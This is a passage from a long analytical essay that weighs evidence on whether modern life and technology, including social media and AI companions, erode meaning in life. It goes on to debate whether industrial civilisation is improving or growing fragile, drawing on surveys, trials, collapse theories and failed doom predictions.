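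A simpler objection is that the structure of the brain has hardly changed since Homer. If Europeans began to think differently in the seventeenth century, the cause must be schools, trade, religion or science, and "left hemisphere" and "right hemisphere" are only names for the two ways of thinking. McGilchrist partly accepts this, writing that he would be surprised but not unhappy to learn that his two ways of being in the world had nothing to do with the hemispheres. Without the brain science, his argument is close to Carlyle's.

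### How meaningful do people say their lives are?

Humanum Review's *Meaning at risk in the age of automated information processing* explains that the psychologists Frank Martela and Michael Steger divide meaning in life into coherence, purpose and significance. A meaningful life, on this view, makes sense to the person living it, has a direction and seems to matter. Steger's Meaning in Life Questionnaire, the most widely used modern measure, has five statements about whether people have found meaning and five about whether they are searching for it. The first five include "I have a good sense of what makes my life meaningful" and "My life has no clear purpose". People rate each statement from 1 to 7, and researchers reverse the rating for the negative one, so a 3 counts as 5. Someone who gives the four positive statements 5, 5, 4 and 6 and the negative one 3 has an average score of 5.

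Heintzelman and King (2014), in *Life Is Pretty Meaningful*, collected 122 average scores on these five statements from 62 articles, covering 27,635 people. The overall average was 4.56, and only ten averages fell below the midpoint of 4. On an older scale with the same range, 8,069 people averaged 5.14, and even a group of patients in hospital for alcoholism averaged 4.47. In a large American survey from 2008, people rated the statement that their life had a clear sense of purpose. Of the five possible answers, 59 per cent chose one of the top two and 9 per cent chose one of the bottom two. Heintzelman and King point out that a writer in *The Atlantic* called it good news that 60 per cent of Americans were happy, but found it worrying that only 60 per cent had a purpose.

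These numbers are less reliable than they look. A score of 4.56 is not far above neutral, and results depend on which questions are asked. In one paper, Japanese adults averaged 5.13 on the older scale, while another Japanese sample averaged 3.94 on Steger's. Trivial things also affect the ratings. Heintzelman and King describe an experiment in which people who saw sixteen photographs of trees in the order of the seasons then rated their lives as more meaningful than people who saw them in random order.

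Hill, Burrow and colleagues (2015), in *Life Is Pretty Meaningful and/or Purposeful*, add that a single conclusion can blur the difference between meaning and purpose. Jeffery and Shackelford (2015) object that believing one's life has meaning does not make it so. Heintzelman and King reply to this sort of objection that psychologists are trying to measure an experience, which only the person who has it can report. That seems fair. People's reports contradict the claim that meaning is generally low, so a critic such as Kingsnorth can still judge that people are content with the wrong things, but he can't claim that most of them feel their lives are empty.

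People also agree about where meaning comes from more than the culture premise suggests. When Pew Research Center (2021) asked nearly 19,000 adults in 17 rich economies what made their lives meaningful, family was the most common answer in 14 of them. A legislator who argued that the AI companion keeps parents from their children would be appealing to a widely shared ideal.

### Is meaning falling?

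Believers in a meaning crisis most often cite a finding from *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (Oishi and Diener, 2014). Oishi and Diener used a 2007 Gallup poll in which people in 132 countries answered yes or no when asked whether their life had "an important purpose or meaning". On average 91 per cent said yes. The share was above 90 per cent in Sierra Leone and Malawi, but between 60 and 90 per cent in France, Japan and Hong Kong. Poorer countries scored higher, partly because their people were more religious. Religion still explained part of the difference after Oishi and Diener allowed for education, fertility and individualism.

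Life satisfaction, by contrast, was higher in richer countries. The review *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* reports a correlation of −0.33 between countries' average meaning and average satisfaction. But Oishi says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life* that Americans who are more satisfied with their lives also report more meaning. So the comparison between countries does not show that an individual who gets richer is likely to lose her sense of purpose.

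The comparison also doesn't show that meaning has declined. France and Malawi differ in language, history, family size and much else, and no one asked the French the same question in 1907, so their answers can't be compared over time. In the United States, which is rich and highly mechanised, more than 90 per cent said their lives had meaning. Oishi and Diener hoped to follow countries over time to see whether prosperity reduces religion and meaning.

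*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first survey in a project designed to follow individuals over time. The survey covered 202,898 people in 22 countries and included questions about how worthwhile people find what they do and whether they understand their purpose in life. On a ten-point index that combines these answers with happiness, health, character and relationships, Indonesia scored 8.47, the United States 7.18 and Japan 5.93. When the index also included financial security, people who attended religious services more than once a week averaged 7.67, and those who never went averaged 6.86. Happier people may find it easier to attend, so the gap does not measure the effect of attending.

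Older people in the study report more meaning than younger ones. Perhaps people find more meaning as they age, or today's young adults belong to a generation that will always have less. Researchers need years of data from the same people to tell these explanations apart. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62 per cent of participants took part in the second survey, on average about 14 months after the first. People's sense of meaning usually changes little over one or two years, so the study cannot yet show a trend.

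Britain has the best annual series. Since 2011 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) has asked adults how worthwhile they feel the things they do are, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rose from about 7.7 in 2011–12 to nearly 7.9 just before the pandemic, while smartphones spread to most of the population. By 2022–23 it was back at about 7.7. Life satisfaction has followed a similar path. *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (ONS, 2026) gives an average of 7.5 for early 2026, compared with 7.7 in early 2019. The pandemic explains the timing of this fall better than a slow loss of meaning does.

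Some American figures have fallen further. More than 80 per cent of new college students in 1967 said it was very important to develop a meaningful philosophy of life, compared with about 40 per cent in 1987. But the question measured whether students wanted such a philosophy, not whether they had one, and the fall came before most of them owned a computer. The closest thing to a real decline in meaning is among teenagers. In the annual Monitoring the Future survey, the share of American school students who agree that their life is not very useful has risen sharply since about 2012. No long-running data series shows a decline in meaning among adults.

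People may have lost a sense of meaning before the surveys began. Vervaeke and Weber both describe a change that took centuries, most of which was supposed to have happened by then. Historians may find traces of it in letters and diaries, but nobody can work out from these how meaningful the average person found life.

### Deaths of despair

In 2015 the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton showed that death rates among white Americans aged 45 to 54 had been rising since the late 1990s, after falling for decades. Suicide, drug overdoses and alcoholic liver disease caused much of the increase, mostly among people without a university degree. Case and Deaton later called these "deaths of despair". They blame an expensive health system and the slow collapse of a working-class way of life, as steady jobs, marriage, unions and churches declined.

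A rival explanation is that dangerous drugs became easier to get. When the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1996, five states required doctors to prescribe such drugs on triplicate forms, and its manufacturer marketed it less there. Abby Alpert and colleagues showed in 2022 that overdose deaths then grew much more slowly in those states than elsewhere in the country. A greater sense of meaning in the five states, which included New York and Texas, seems unlikely to explain the difference. Overdose deaths nationwide also fell by about a quarter in 2024, with no obvious sign that people were finding their lives more meaningful.

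Declining religious practice may have contributed to deaths of despair. In 2023 Tyler Giles, Daniel Hungerman and Tamar Oostrom found that church attendance fell and these deaths rose where states repealed laws that kept shops closed on Sundays. This supports Case and Deaton's view that communal life protects people, but the cause in that study was a change in the law rather than technology. Europeans use much the same industrial technology as Americans, yet Case and Deaton stress that Europe has not had a comparable rise in these deaths.

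### Teenagers and social media

The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused a steep rise in teenage anxiety and depression after about 2012. In 2019, however, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski calculated from surveys of more than 350,000 British and American adolescents that digital technology explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge reply that this average mixes television with Instagram and boys with girls. They put the correlation for girls and social media alone at about 0.15 to 0.2.

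If half of all teenagers were distressed and half were heavy users of social media, a correlation of 0.06 would mean that 53 per cent of heavy users were distressed, compared with 47 per cent of light users. With a correlation of 0.2, the figures would be 60 and 40 per cent. A difference of that size would matter a great deal to a school, even though social media use would account for only 4 per cent of the variation in distress. But neither correlation shows what causes what. In a review of Haidt's book, the psychologist Candice Odgers argued that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more often and in different ways.

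Experiments can settle that question, at least for adults. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid more than 35,000 people to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 American election, and published the results in 2025. Those who stayed away for six weeks felt better than those who stayed away for one, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. A gain of 0.06 would move a person from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. Noah Castelo and colleagues found larger improvements in a 2025 study of 467 adults who agreed to block the internet on their phones for two weeks. Some of the gain seems to have come from what people did instead, such as exercising and meeting friends. In a Danish trial of 89 families, published in 2024, parents reported fewer emotional and social difficulties in children who gave up most of their leisure screen time for two weeks, but the parents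 knew which group their children were in.

Haidt has a good reply to the small effects. A girl who leaves Instagram alone may lose touch with her friends, so a trial that removes one person at a time can miss the benefit of everybody leaving. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found evidence of such a benefit among American college students. On average, the students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it, but they would have paid about $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, give it up. Orben and colleagues have designed a trial in Bradford that comes closer to testing Haidt's point, because it limits social media for whole year groups.

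Haidt is probably right that heavy use harms some teenagers, and his critics are right that nobody has shown it to be the main cause of the rise in distress. The evidence linking heavy use to a loss of meaning is weaker still, because almost all of these studies measured mood or symptoms. People can be anxious without lacking meaning, as when a student worries about an exam because she cares about becoming a doctor.

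### Chatbots and loneliness

The invented company's directors wanted two years to study their AI companion. Researchers have now run a few real studies, but most lasted a month or less. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in 2025 that talking to an AI companion gave immediate relief from loneliness, about as much as talking to another person and more than watching videos. In 2026, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues published a study of about 300 first-year students. They asked some to text a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks, and others to text a supportive chatbot or write a short journal entry. Those who texted another student became less lonely, but the chatbot helped no more than the journal.

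Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in 2025 with 981 adults. They randomly assigned people to a text or voice chatbot, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The type of chatbot and conversation had small and mixed effects. People who talked to the chatbot longest each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonelier people may have talked longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether chatbots make people lonelier.

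In trials with about 3,500 people, reported in December 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues adjusted how strongly an AI model behaved as if it wanted a relationship. People became most attached to moderately warm versions, but a month of regular conversations brought no clear benefit to their mental or social health. This result could tempt companies that earn money from attachment, because it suggests a product can keep its customers without helping them. The trials do not show the loop described earlier, in which companions make people lonelier and lonelier people buy more companions. To find that, researchers would need to follow users for years and compare them with similar people who had no access.

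### Which activities does AI take over?

The philosopher Sven Nyholm, who teaches the ethics of AI in Munich, argues in Tubali's *The hidden cost of letting AI make your life easier* that AI's effect on meaning depends on which activities it takes over. He thinks it threatens meaning if it takes over the activities people find meaningful and leaves them the rest, and increases meaning if it does the reverse. He worries most about achievement. Someone who signs a good poem that a language model wrote has not shown that she can write one.

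Nyholm's example is the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, who later said the game had lost its meaning for him. Aja Huang of Google DeepMind sat opposite Lee and placed the stones for the program. Nyholm fears that many jobs will become like Huang's role in the match, because the intelligence in the work will lie elsewhere. But Huang was one of AlphaGo's main programmers and had more claim to the achievement than almost anyone. He was also a strong amateur player, so Tubali is wrong to suggest that he may not have fully understood the rules. Other professionals kept playing Go, and Minkyu Shin and colleagues found in 2023 that their moves had become better and more original since AlphaGo.

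Experiments on work fit Nyholm's distinction fairly well. In 2025 Suqing Wu and colleagues reported four experiments with 3,562 people, some of whom used a chatbot for tasks such as writing a performance review or generating ideas. The chatbot improved their work, but when they then did a different task without it, they were more bored and less interested than people who had worked alone throughout. In a trial published the same year, 238 doctors in Los Angeles either wrote their notes as usual or used one of two AI systems that listened to appointments and drafted the notes. One system cut the time spent on notes by about a tenth, and doctors in both AI groups reported slightly less burnout. Nyholm would like AI to take over this kind of work, which few people go into medicine to do.

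Most of the longer studies cover older technology. Milena Nikolova and colleagues compared 14 industries in 20 European countries between 2005 and 2021, and estimated that doubling the use of robots lowered workers' ratings of how meaningful their work was by only about 1 per cent. This is one of the few studies that directly link a technology to meaning. Osea Giuntella and colleagues followed German workers from 2000 to 2020 and found no clear harm to well-being in the occupations most exposed to AI, but their data end before ChatGPT. A much-quoted study, which reported that AI had made 82 per cent of scientists at one company less satisfied with their work, should no longer count as evidence. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where its author had been a student, said it had no confidence in the data.

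The general claim that technology lowers meaning therefore has little support, although particular technologies probably do so for some people. Nyholm's account also leaves out who decides what AI will do. For example, a ward might have 20 nurses who each work 40 hours a week, half on patients and half on paperwork. AI then halves the ward's weekly paperwork from 400 hours to 200. If the hospital keeps all 20 nurses, each can spend 30 hours a week with patients. If it keeps only the 15 it needs to provide the same care as before, each spends about 27 hours with patients, and five nurses lose work they may have loved. A hospital that has to match a cheaper rival's prices will find it hard to keep all 20.

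## Is industrial civilisation getting better, or more fragile?

People want health, food, education and safety as well as a purpose, and by these measures several well-known writers consider industrial civilisation a great success. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued this in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), as did the Swedish physician Hans Rosling in *Factfulness* (2018). Both relied on long data series like those the economist Max Roser and his colleagues publish on the website Our World in Data. Roser himself says that the world is awful, that it is much better than it was, and that it could be much better still.

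*Development in Progress* (2024), from Schmachtenberger and Stein's publishing venture, the Consilience Project, is a long reply to such optimism. It mainly objects that people count the benefits of an invention and ignore its externalities, meaning the harm done to outsiders, nature or later generations. It accuses the optimists of cherry-picking and re-examines four of their favourite trends.

### Four disputed trends

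The Consilience Project accepts that people live longer, but objects that much of the gain comes from falling infant mortality and that the extra years are often miserable. The first objection is odd, because preventing children's deaths is itself a great benefit. Around 1800 roughly four in ten children died before they were five, and now fewer than four in a hundred do. People who survive early childhood also live longer. In England and Wales a five-year-old could expect to live to 55 in 1841, and can now expect to live to 82. On the second objection, the World Health Organization estimates that life expectancy rose by a little over six years between 2000 and 2019, and healthy life expectancy by a little over five. Most of the added time was therefore healthy, although people also spent nearly a year longer in poor health.

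Several of the declines in the article are American rather than global. Life expectancy in the United States fell after 2014 but reached a record 79 years in 2024. Suicide has become more common among young Americans, while the worldwide rate fell by about 40 per cent between 1990 and 2021. On these factual questions, the evidence favours the optimists. More data will not settle how to weigh a child's survival against an old man's loneliness in a care home, because that is a disagreement about what to count.

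Both sides can quote correct figures on poverty. The article reports that poverty, measured at $6.85 a day, has barely fallen in thirty years. According to the World Bank, about 3.5 billion people lived below that line in 2024, hardly fewer than in 1990. But world population grew by more than half over that period, so the share of people below the line fell from about 69 to 44 per cent. Which figure matters depends on whether one is asking how much hardship exists or what a newborn child can expect. At the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, now $3 a day, the number of people has fallen too, from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 800 million.

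The article also objects that measures in dollars overlook food that people grow or gather for themselves. Household surveys usually put a value on such food, though estimates for earlier centuries are much rougher. The economic historian Michail Moatsos instead asked whether people could afford a basic diet, shelter and heating. He estimates that about three-quarters of humanity could not in 1820, compared with about a tenth in 2018. But Roser warned in 2025 that extreme poverty could soon rise again, because most of the remaining poor live in countries whose economies are hardly growing.

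On education, the Consilience Project concedes that far more people can read than in 1800 but argues that schools are getting worse. There is good evidence for this. Average scores in the OECD's tests of 15-year-olds fell sharply in rich countries between 2018 and 2022. In 2022 Alexis Le Nestour and colleagues reported that people who had completed five years of school were no more likely to be able to read than similar people decades earlier across the developing world, and were less likely in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

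Even if schools get worse, more children can learn to read when more of them finish school. If 40 of every 100 children finish primary school and 80 per cent of those can read, there are 32 readers. If 90 later finish and only 60 per cent can read, there are 54. The article also describes the loss of aristocratic tutoring as regrettable, but very few children ever had a private tutor.

The dispute about violence depends on whether one counts wars, deaths or weapons. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in any year since 1946, when its data begin, so the article's claim that wars have become more common is correct. But fighting killed about 1.6 of every 100,000 people in the world that year, compared with more than 20 in 1950, during the Korean War. The article's figure for the destructive energy available for war, "trillions-fold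 greater" than ever before, is far too high. All the explosives of the Second World War had a force of roughly three megatons, and today's nuclear weapons have perhaps a thousand times that, which is still an alarming increase.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, which allowed manufacturers to build more powerful and efficient ones. The lead came out of the exhaust, and people breathed it in. A century later, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

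The Consilience Project's article misreports some of the harm from lead. It cites a 2015 assessment that leaded petrol had reduced humanity's total IQ by nearly a billion points. The closest match is a 2022 study by Michael McFarland and colleagues, which estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million points to lead, or between two and three each. The article also gives figures for 2019 of 5.5 million deaths from heart disease and 785 million IQ points lost by young children. Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana published these estimates in 2023, but their IQ figure was 765 million. They counted lead from every source, including paint, cookware and battery recycling, so their numbers do not measure the harm done by petrol. Their estimate of deaths ranged from 2.3 to 8.3 million, and the Global Burden of Disease study had put the total for the same year at about 900,000.

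Even with this correction, leaded petrol is still one of the worst inventions in history, and its benefits do little to justify it, because engineers could have achieved most of them in other ways. Researchers at General Motors knew that alcohol also stopped knocking, but the company could patent the lead additive. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery hallucinated and died after making it, and the next year public-health experts warned that it would slowly poison the public. The article mostly blames such disasters on naivety, but in this case greed and weak regulation explain more. Regulation did eventually work, and the average level of lead in young American children's blood has fallen by more than 90 per cent since the late 1970s.

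### Artificial fertiliser

The second case is much harder to judge. Plants need nitrogen but cannot use it directly from the air. In 1909 Fritz Haber combined it with hydrogen to make ammonia, and by 1913 Carl Bosch had turned his method into an industrial process. Vaclav Smil estimated that about two-fifths of the world's people around 2000 depended on the resulting fertiliser for their food. In 2008 Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated that nearly half did. Either share of today's population would be more than three billion people.

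The process also supplied Germany with explosives in the First World War. The fertiliser does great damage to water and the climate. Crops take up only about half of the nitrogen that farmers apply. Much of the rest washes into rivers and feeds algae, which use up oxygen when they decay. In 2008 scientists counted more than 400 coastal "dead zones" with too little oxygen for most fish. Some of the nitrogen escapes as nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas. The Consilience Project estimates that the fertiliser supply chain produces about 2 per cent of global emissions.

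Its list of harms also includes obesity, city life and the clearing of the Amazon for cattle, on the ground that fewer people would want beef if fertiliser had not allowed so many to be born. This reasoning is poor because an invention that keeps people alive is not to blame for everything they later do. A critic could use the same reasoning to blame vaccines for the traffic that comes with a larger population.

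The article recommends regenerative farming, which restores the soil with compost, cover crops and mixed planting. Such methods can help, but a sudden switch is dangerous. Sri Lanka banned imports of artificial fertiliser in April 2021, its rice harvest fell by about a fifth, and the government lifted the ban for most crops within seven months. Using fertiliser more carefully has worked better. Between 2005 and 2015 Zhenling Cui and colleagues helped nearly 21 million Chinese farmers apply it in better amounts and at better times. Yields rose by about 11 per cent while the farmers used around a sixth less nitrogen. Much of the harm therefore comes from careless use, which farmers can reduce without growing less food.

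### Are harmful inventions typical?

Besides these two cases, the Consilience Project names asbestos, the pesticide DDT, the painkiller Vioxx and thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. It insists that they are not outliers. But a list of disasters can't show how common they are, and a list of successes such as antiseptics, spectacles and bicycles would prove just as little. To learn what is typical, a researcher has to start with a complete set of inventions and see how they turned out.

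Nicholas Downing and colleagues tracked the safety of the 222 new medicines that American regulators approved between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 71 (32 per cent) later received a serious safety warning or were withdrawn, though only three left the market for safety reasons. Unexpected side effects were therefore common but rarely calamitous, in a field where companies must test products on people first. Makers of industrial chemicals usually do much less testing, and nobody has a comparable count for those chemicals.

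The worst invention may also matter more than the typical one. If a single technology could do more harm than a thousand good ones could repair, as Bostrom supposed with his "black ball", civilisation would not be safe just because most inventions are harmless.

### What crossing a planetary boundary means

Scientists led by Johan Rockström proposed the planetary boundaries in 2009. They chose nine processes that keep the Earth in roughly the state in which farming and cities developed, and estimated how far people could safely disturb each one. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2026*, humanity has crossed seven of the nine boundaries and is further past each of the seven than ever before. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* reports that four are in the high-risk zone: climate change,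 the loss of living nature, the flows of nitrogen and phosphorus, and synthetic substances. Only the ozone layer and the global load of airborne particles are still within their limits.

Scientists place the boundaries before the suspected thresholds, with a buffer for what they do not know, as *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* explains. The Consilience Project is therefore wrong to call the boundaries "point-of-no-return thresholds". For carbon dioxide, the boundary is 350 parts per million and the high-risk zone begins at 450. Correio do Estado's *Sinal de alerta global* gives the 2025 level as about 426. Climate change still counts as high-risk because of a second measure, the extra heat that human activity traps. A point of no return is closer to what scientists call a tipping point, beyond which a change keeps itself going. *Diagnosing earth's tipping points* describes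 16 parts of the Earth that may have one, including the Greenland ice sheet and the Amazon rainforest.

The count of seven also mixes different kinds of limit. *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* criticises the limit for synthetic substances, which researchers set at zero because only their absence would be completely safe. Any amount crosses that limit, so crossing it does not show how serious the pollution is. Correio do Estado reports that scientists cannot track three of the seven from year to year because new data arrive irregularly.

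People have become healthier and richer while damaging nature, and in 2010 Ciara Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues asked how both could be true. They rejected the idea that human welfare had only seemed to improve. The evidence suggested that the benefits of more food had outweighed the losses from nature's decline, and that technology had made people less dependent on local nature. But they could not rule out that the damage would harm people later.

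### Lessons from dead states

The American anthropologist Joseph Tainter, in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, laws, soldiers and specialists, and that each addition tends to achieve less than the one before. If each new layer of administration uses 10 units of grain a year, and four successive layers return 30, 20, 10 and 5 units, together they still return 65 units while using 40, but the fourth returns 5 fewer than it uses. A society that keeps adding such layers uses up its reserves, until a drought or an invasion that it would once have survived breaks it apart. Tainter's main example is the western Roman Empire, which ran out of rich neighbours to plunder and then paid its army by raising taxes and putting less silver in its coins.

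Improving computer chips takes a growing number of researchers, which fits Tainter's pattern of diminishing returns. But diminishing returns can still be positive, and Tainter accepted that a new source of energy can postpone the problem. Societies can also simplify before they collapse. The eastern Roman Empire lost its richest provinces in the seventh century, cut back its army and administration, and lasted until 1453.

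Peter Turchin, a Russian-born scientist who applies mathematics to history, puts more weight on rivalry among elites. He compares it to musical chairs. With ten chairs, doubling the number of players from eleven to twenty-two raises the number of losers from one to twelve. Some of the ambitious people who lose out turn against the system. Turchin's index of political stress multiplies together the discontent of ordinary people, the competition within the elite and the weakness of the state. If each rises by half, the index more than triples, since 1.5³ is about 3.4.

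In 2010 Turchin predicted in *Nature* that instability would grow in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. The American riots of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 make this look like a good forecast, but it was imprecise, and a single success cannot show that elite competition was the cause. Turchin does not think such periods have to end in ruin. He cites Britain in the 1830s and 1840s, where reform and emigration relieved the pressure.

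Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk at Cambridge, links both ideas to inequality in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He uses "Goliath" for a society in which a few people dominate the rest, at first by controlling stored grain, weapons, and land that people cannot easily leave. As the rulers take more, the society becomes brittle, until a shock makes it collapse. Kemp argues that ordinary people often gained from these collapses, and notes that skeletons in western Europe became taller after Rome fell. However, the survivors may have eaten better partly because there were fewer of them, and the archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins has shown that good pottery and tiled roofs became rare. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be far worse, because it would be global, states have nuclear weapons, and few people know how to farm.

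These writers do not always mean the same thing by "collapse". Tainter means a rapid loss of complexity, so he would not count a Chinese dynasty that fell to another with the same bureaucracy. In 2023, Marten Scheffer, Kemp and colleagues used a list of when 324 pre-modern states ended, where such a change of dynasty counts as an ending. They found that the risk of ending rose for about two centuries after a state's foundation and then levelled off. Tainter's stricter definition leaves only a few dozen cases, and some of those are not independent, since several kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean fell together around 1200 BC.

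Studying only the societies that failed can also make a warning sign look more predictive than it is. Suppose that high inequality preceded eight of ten collapses, but that 60 of 100 societies that survived were just as unequal. Then 8 of the 68 unequal societies collapsed, or 12 per cent, compared with 9 per cent of all 110. Inequality would be a weak predictor of collapse, even though it preceded most of the collapses.

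Older cases may make a global economy look either safer or more fragile than it is. Most Romans lived by farming and could go on doing so without an emperor, whereas a modern city would starve within weeks if its fuel and electricity failed. But a modern country can import grain after a bad harvest, which a medieval district often could not do. Industrial societies have also recovered quickly from terrible damage. By 1960 West Germany and Japan were both richer than before the war, though they had help from a United States that was still intact.

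### The danger of standing still

Some writers think fear of technology is the greater threat. Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm backs AI companies, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He argued that societies which stop growing start fighting over what they have and eventually collapse. He listed sustainability and the precautionary principle as enemy ideas, and said that slowing AI would cause preventable deaths, which he called a form of murder.

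Andreessen is right that delay has victims, and that they are easy to overlook because nobody knows their names. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths, mostly from air pollution, so opponents of nuclear power who kept coal plants open probably caused many deaths. But calling delay murder would condemn every drug trial. In 1960 and 1961 the American official Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety, which spared thousands of families the birth defects it caused. The Consilience Project fairly objects that people who want to accelerate everything do not explain how to stop new solutions from causing worse problems.

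The investor Peter Thiel put the warning in religious terms in four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025. Newspapers reported on the lectures from leaked recordings. He suggested that the Antichrist would win power by talking constantly about catastrophe, then offer peace and safety under a world government that halted science. He mentioned the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky as people of that type.

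Without the theology, Thiel fears the same tyranny as Schmachtenberger, but one that no free neighbour could outlast. His evidence that it is approaching is thin, since governments struggle to enforce even modest treaties and Thunberg has no power to make anyone obey her. Palantir, the company he co-founded, sells software that helps police forces and armies combine data about people, which would be more useful to a would-be tyrant than climate protests.

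### Safer most years

The optimists' data and the pessimists' fears can both be right, because a typical year can get better while the worst possible outcome gets worse. Suppose that in one world, small wars kill 100,000 people every year. In a second world, nuclear weapons deter these wars, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills 100 million. The expected death toll in the second world is a million a year, ten times that of the first. Yet the second world has a 61 per cent chance of getting through fifty years without any war deaths, and a historian who then compared the two records would call it much safer.

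Pinker's figures describe the past, whereas the Consilience Project is most convincing about the future. It weakens its case by denying good news that is compatible with its warnings. Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the rarity of very large wars since 1945 could still be luck. He estimated that the peace would have to last at least another century before the record alone could show that the underlying risk had fallen.

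People can sometimes limit the worst possible damage from a technology without giving up its benefits. The nuclear powers dismantled most of their warheads after 1986 without any loss of medical care. This is harder when the benefit and the danger come from the same knowledge, as they often do in biology.

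## Do earlier false alarms count against today's warnings?

Western writers have announced the decline of their civilisation for centuries, and most of the disasters they predicted never happened. Sceptics conclude that the latest warnings deserve little trust. They often cite *The Idea of Decline in Western History* (1997), in which the American historian Arthur Herman traces such predictions through the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, from the racial theorist Arthur de Gobineau to Spengler and the radical philosopher Herbert Marcuse.

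The economist Arnold Kling explains on the website Econlib that Herman divided pessimists into two groups. Historical pessimists fear that society is destroying what an orderly past achieved. Cultural pessimists think modern society is corrupt and look forward to its end, because they expect something better to replace it. Kling admits that Herman sometimes strains to fit a thinker into either group. Amodei would also be hard to place, since he admires modern democracies but fears what their next invention might do to them.

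A writer for AIER, an American free-market institute, concludes from Herman's book that every new generation of doomsayers "speaks the words of failed prophets of the past". Herman himself was more careful and avoided the question of whether the West really is in decline, as Publishers Weekly's *The Idea of Decline in Western History* points out. Minogue (1997), in *The Appeal of Decline*, adds that talk of decline has become a way to claim political power. That is a reason to check the evidence behind a warning, but a warning can still be true if it benefits the person who gives it.

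Failed optimistic predictions should be counted alongside failed pessimistic ones. In October 1929 the economist Irving Fisher said that share prices had reached a permanently high plateau, and the market crashed within days. Rome provides examples of both kinds of error. About 500 years before the last western emperor lost his throne, the historian Livy thought the morals of his fellow citizens had collapsed. Andersson (2022), in *The Eternal Decline and Fall of Rome*, reviews a history of such complaints by Edward Watts and recommends it as a warning to anyone who tells the same story about modern society, although the western empire did eventually fall.

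### A famine and five metals

The American biologist Paul Ehrlich, who died in March 2026, made predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s because population had outgrown the food supply. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) compares this forecast with what happened. World population has grown from 3.5 to 8.3 billion, yet the yearly death rate has fallen from 12 to 8 per 1,000 people. In developing countries the share of people who were undernourished fell from 37 per cent around 1970 to 8.2 per cent in 2024. Famines did kill a few million people in the 1970s, roughly a hundredth of what Ehrlich had forecast. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* defends his warnings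 as overstated but plausible at the time, though that defence is hard to accept for his prediction that England would not exist in 2000.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the basket cost more than $1,000 after ten years, allowing for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

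Simon's victory proves less than his admirers think. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, followed the same basket through every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of the bets. However, their 99 periods overlap and cover only about eleven separate decades, so a majority of that size could easily be chance. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, shows that Simon would also have won in the 1980s with a basket of 42 commodities. Over the longest period, neither man's prediction looks right. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet* reports Hannah Ritchie's finding that the five metals cost about as much in 2022 as in 1900, although world population had grown roughly fivefold.

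Metal prices are also a poor guide to the state of forests or the climate. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends that included temperature, tropical forest and fish catches. Simon refused, comparing it to a bet on the condition of a running track when he had predicted faster runners. He would have lost on 11 of the 15 trends.

### Radio addicts

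Fears about entertainment return even more regularly than fears of famine. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and she compared them to alcoholics. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, begins with Preston's study and describes a four-stage cycle. People start to worry about a new technology. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, because no theory carries over from the previous technology. Before they finish, the worry moves to a newer technology. Orben finds similar fears about novels in the eighteenth century, and later about comics, television, video games and social media.

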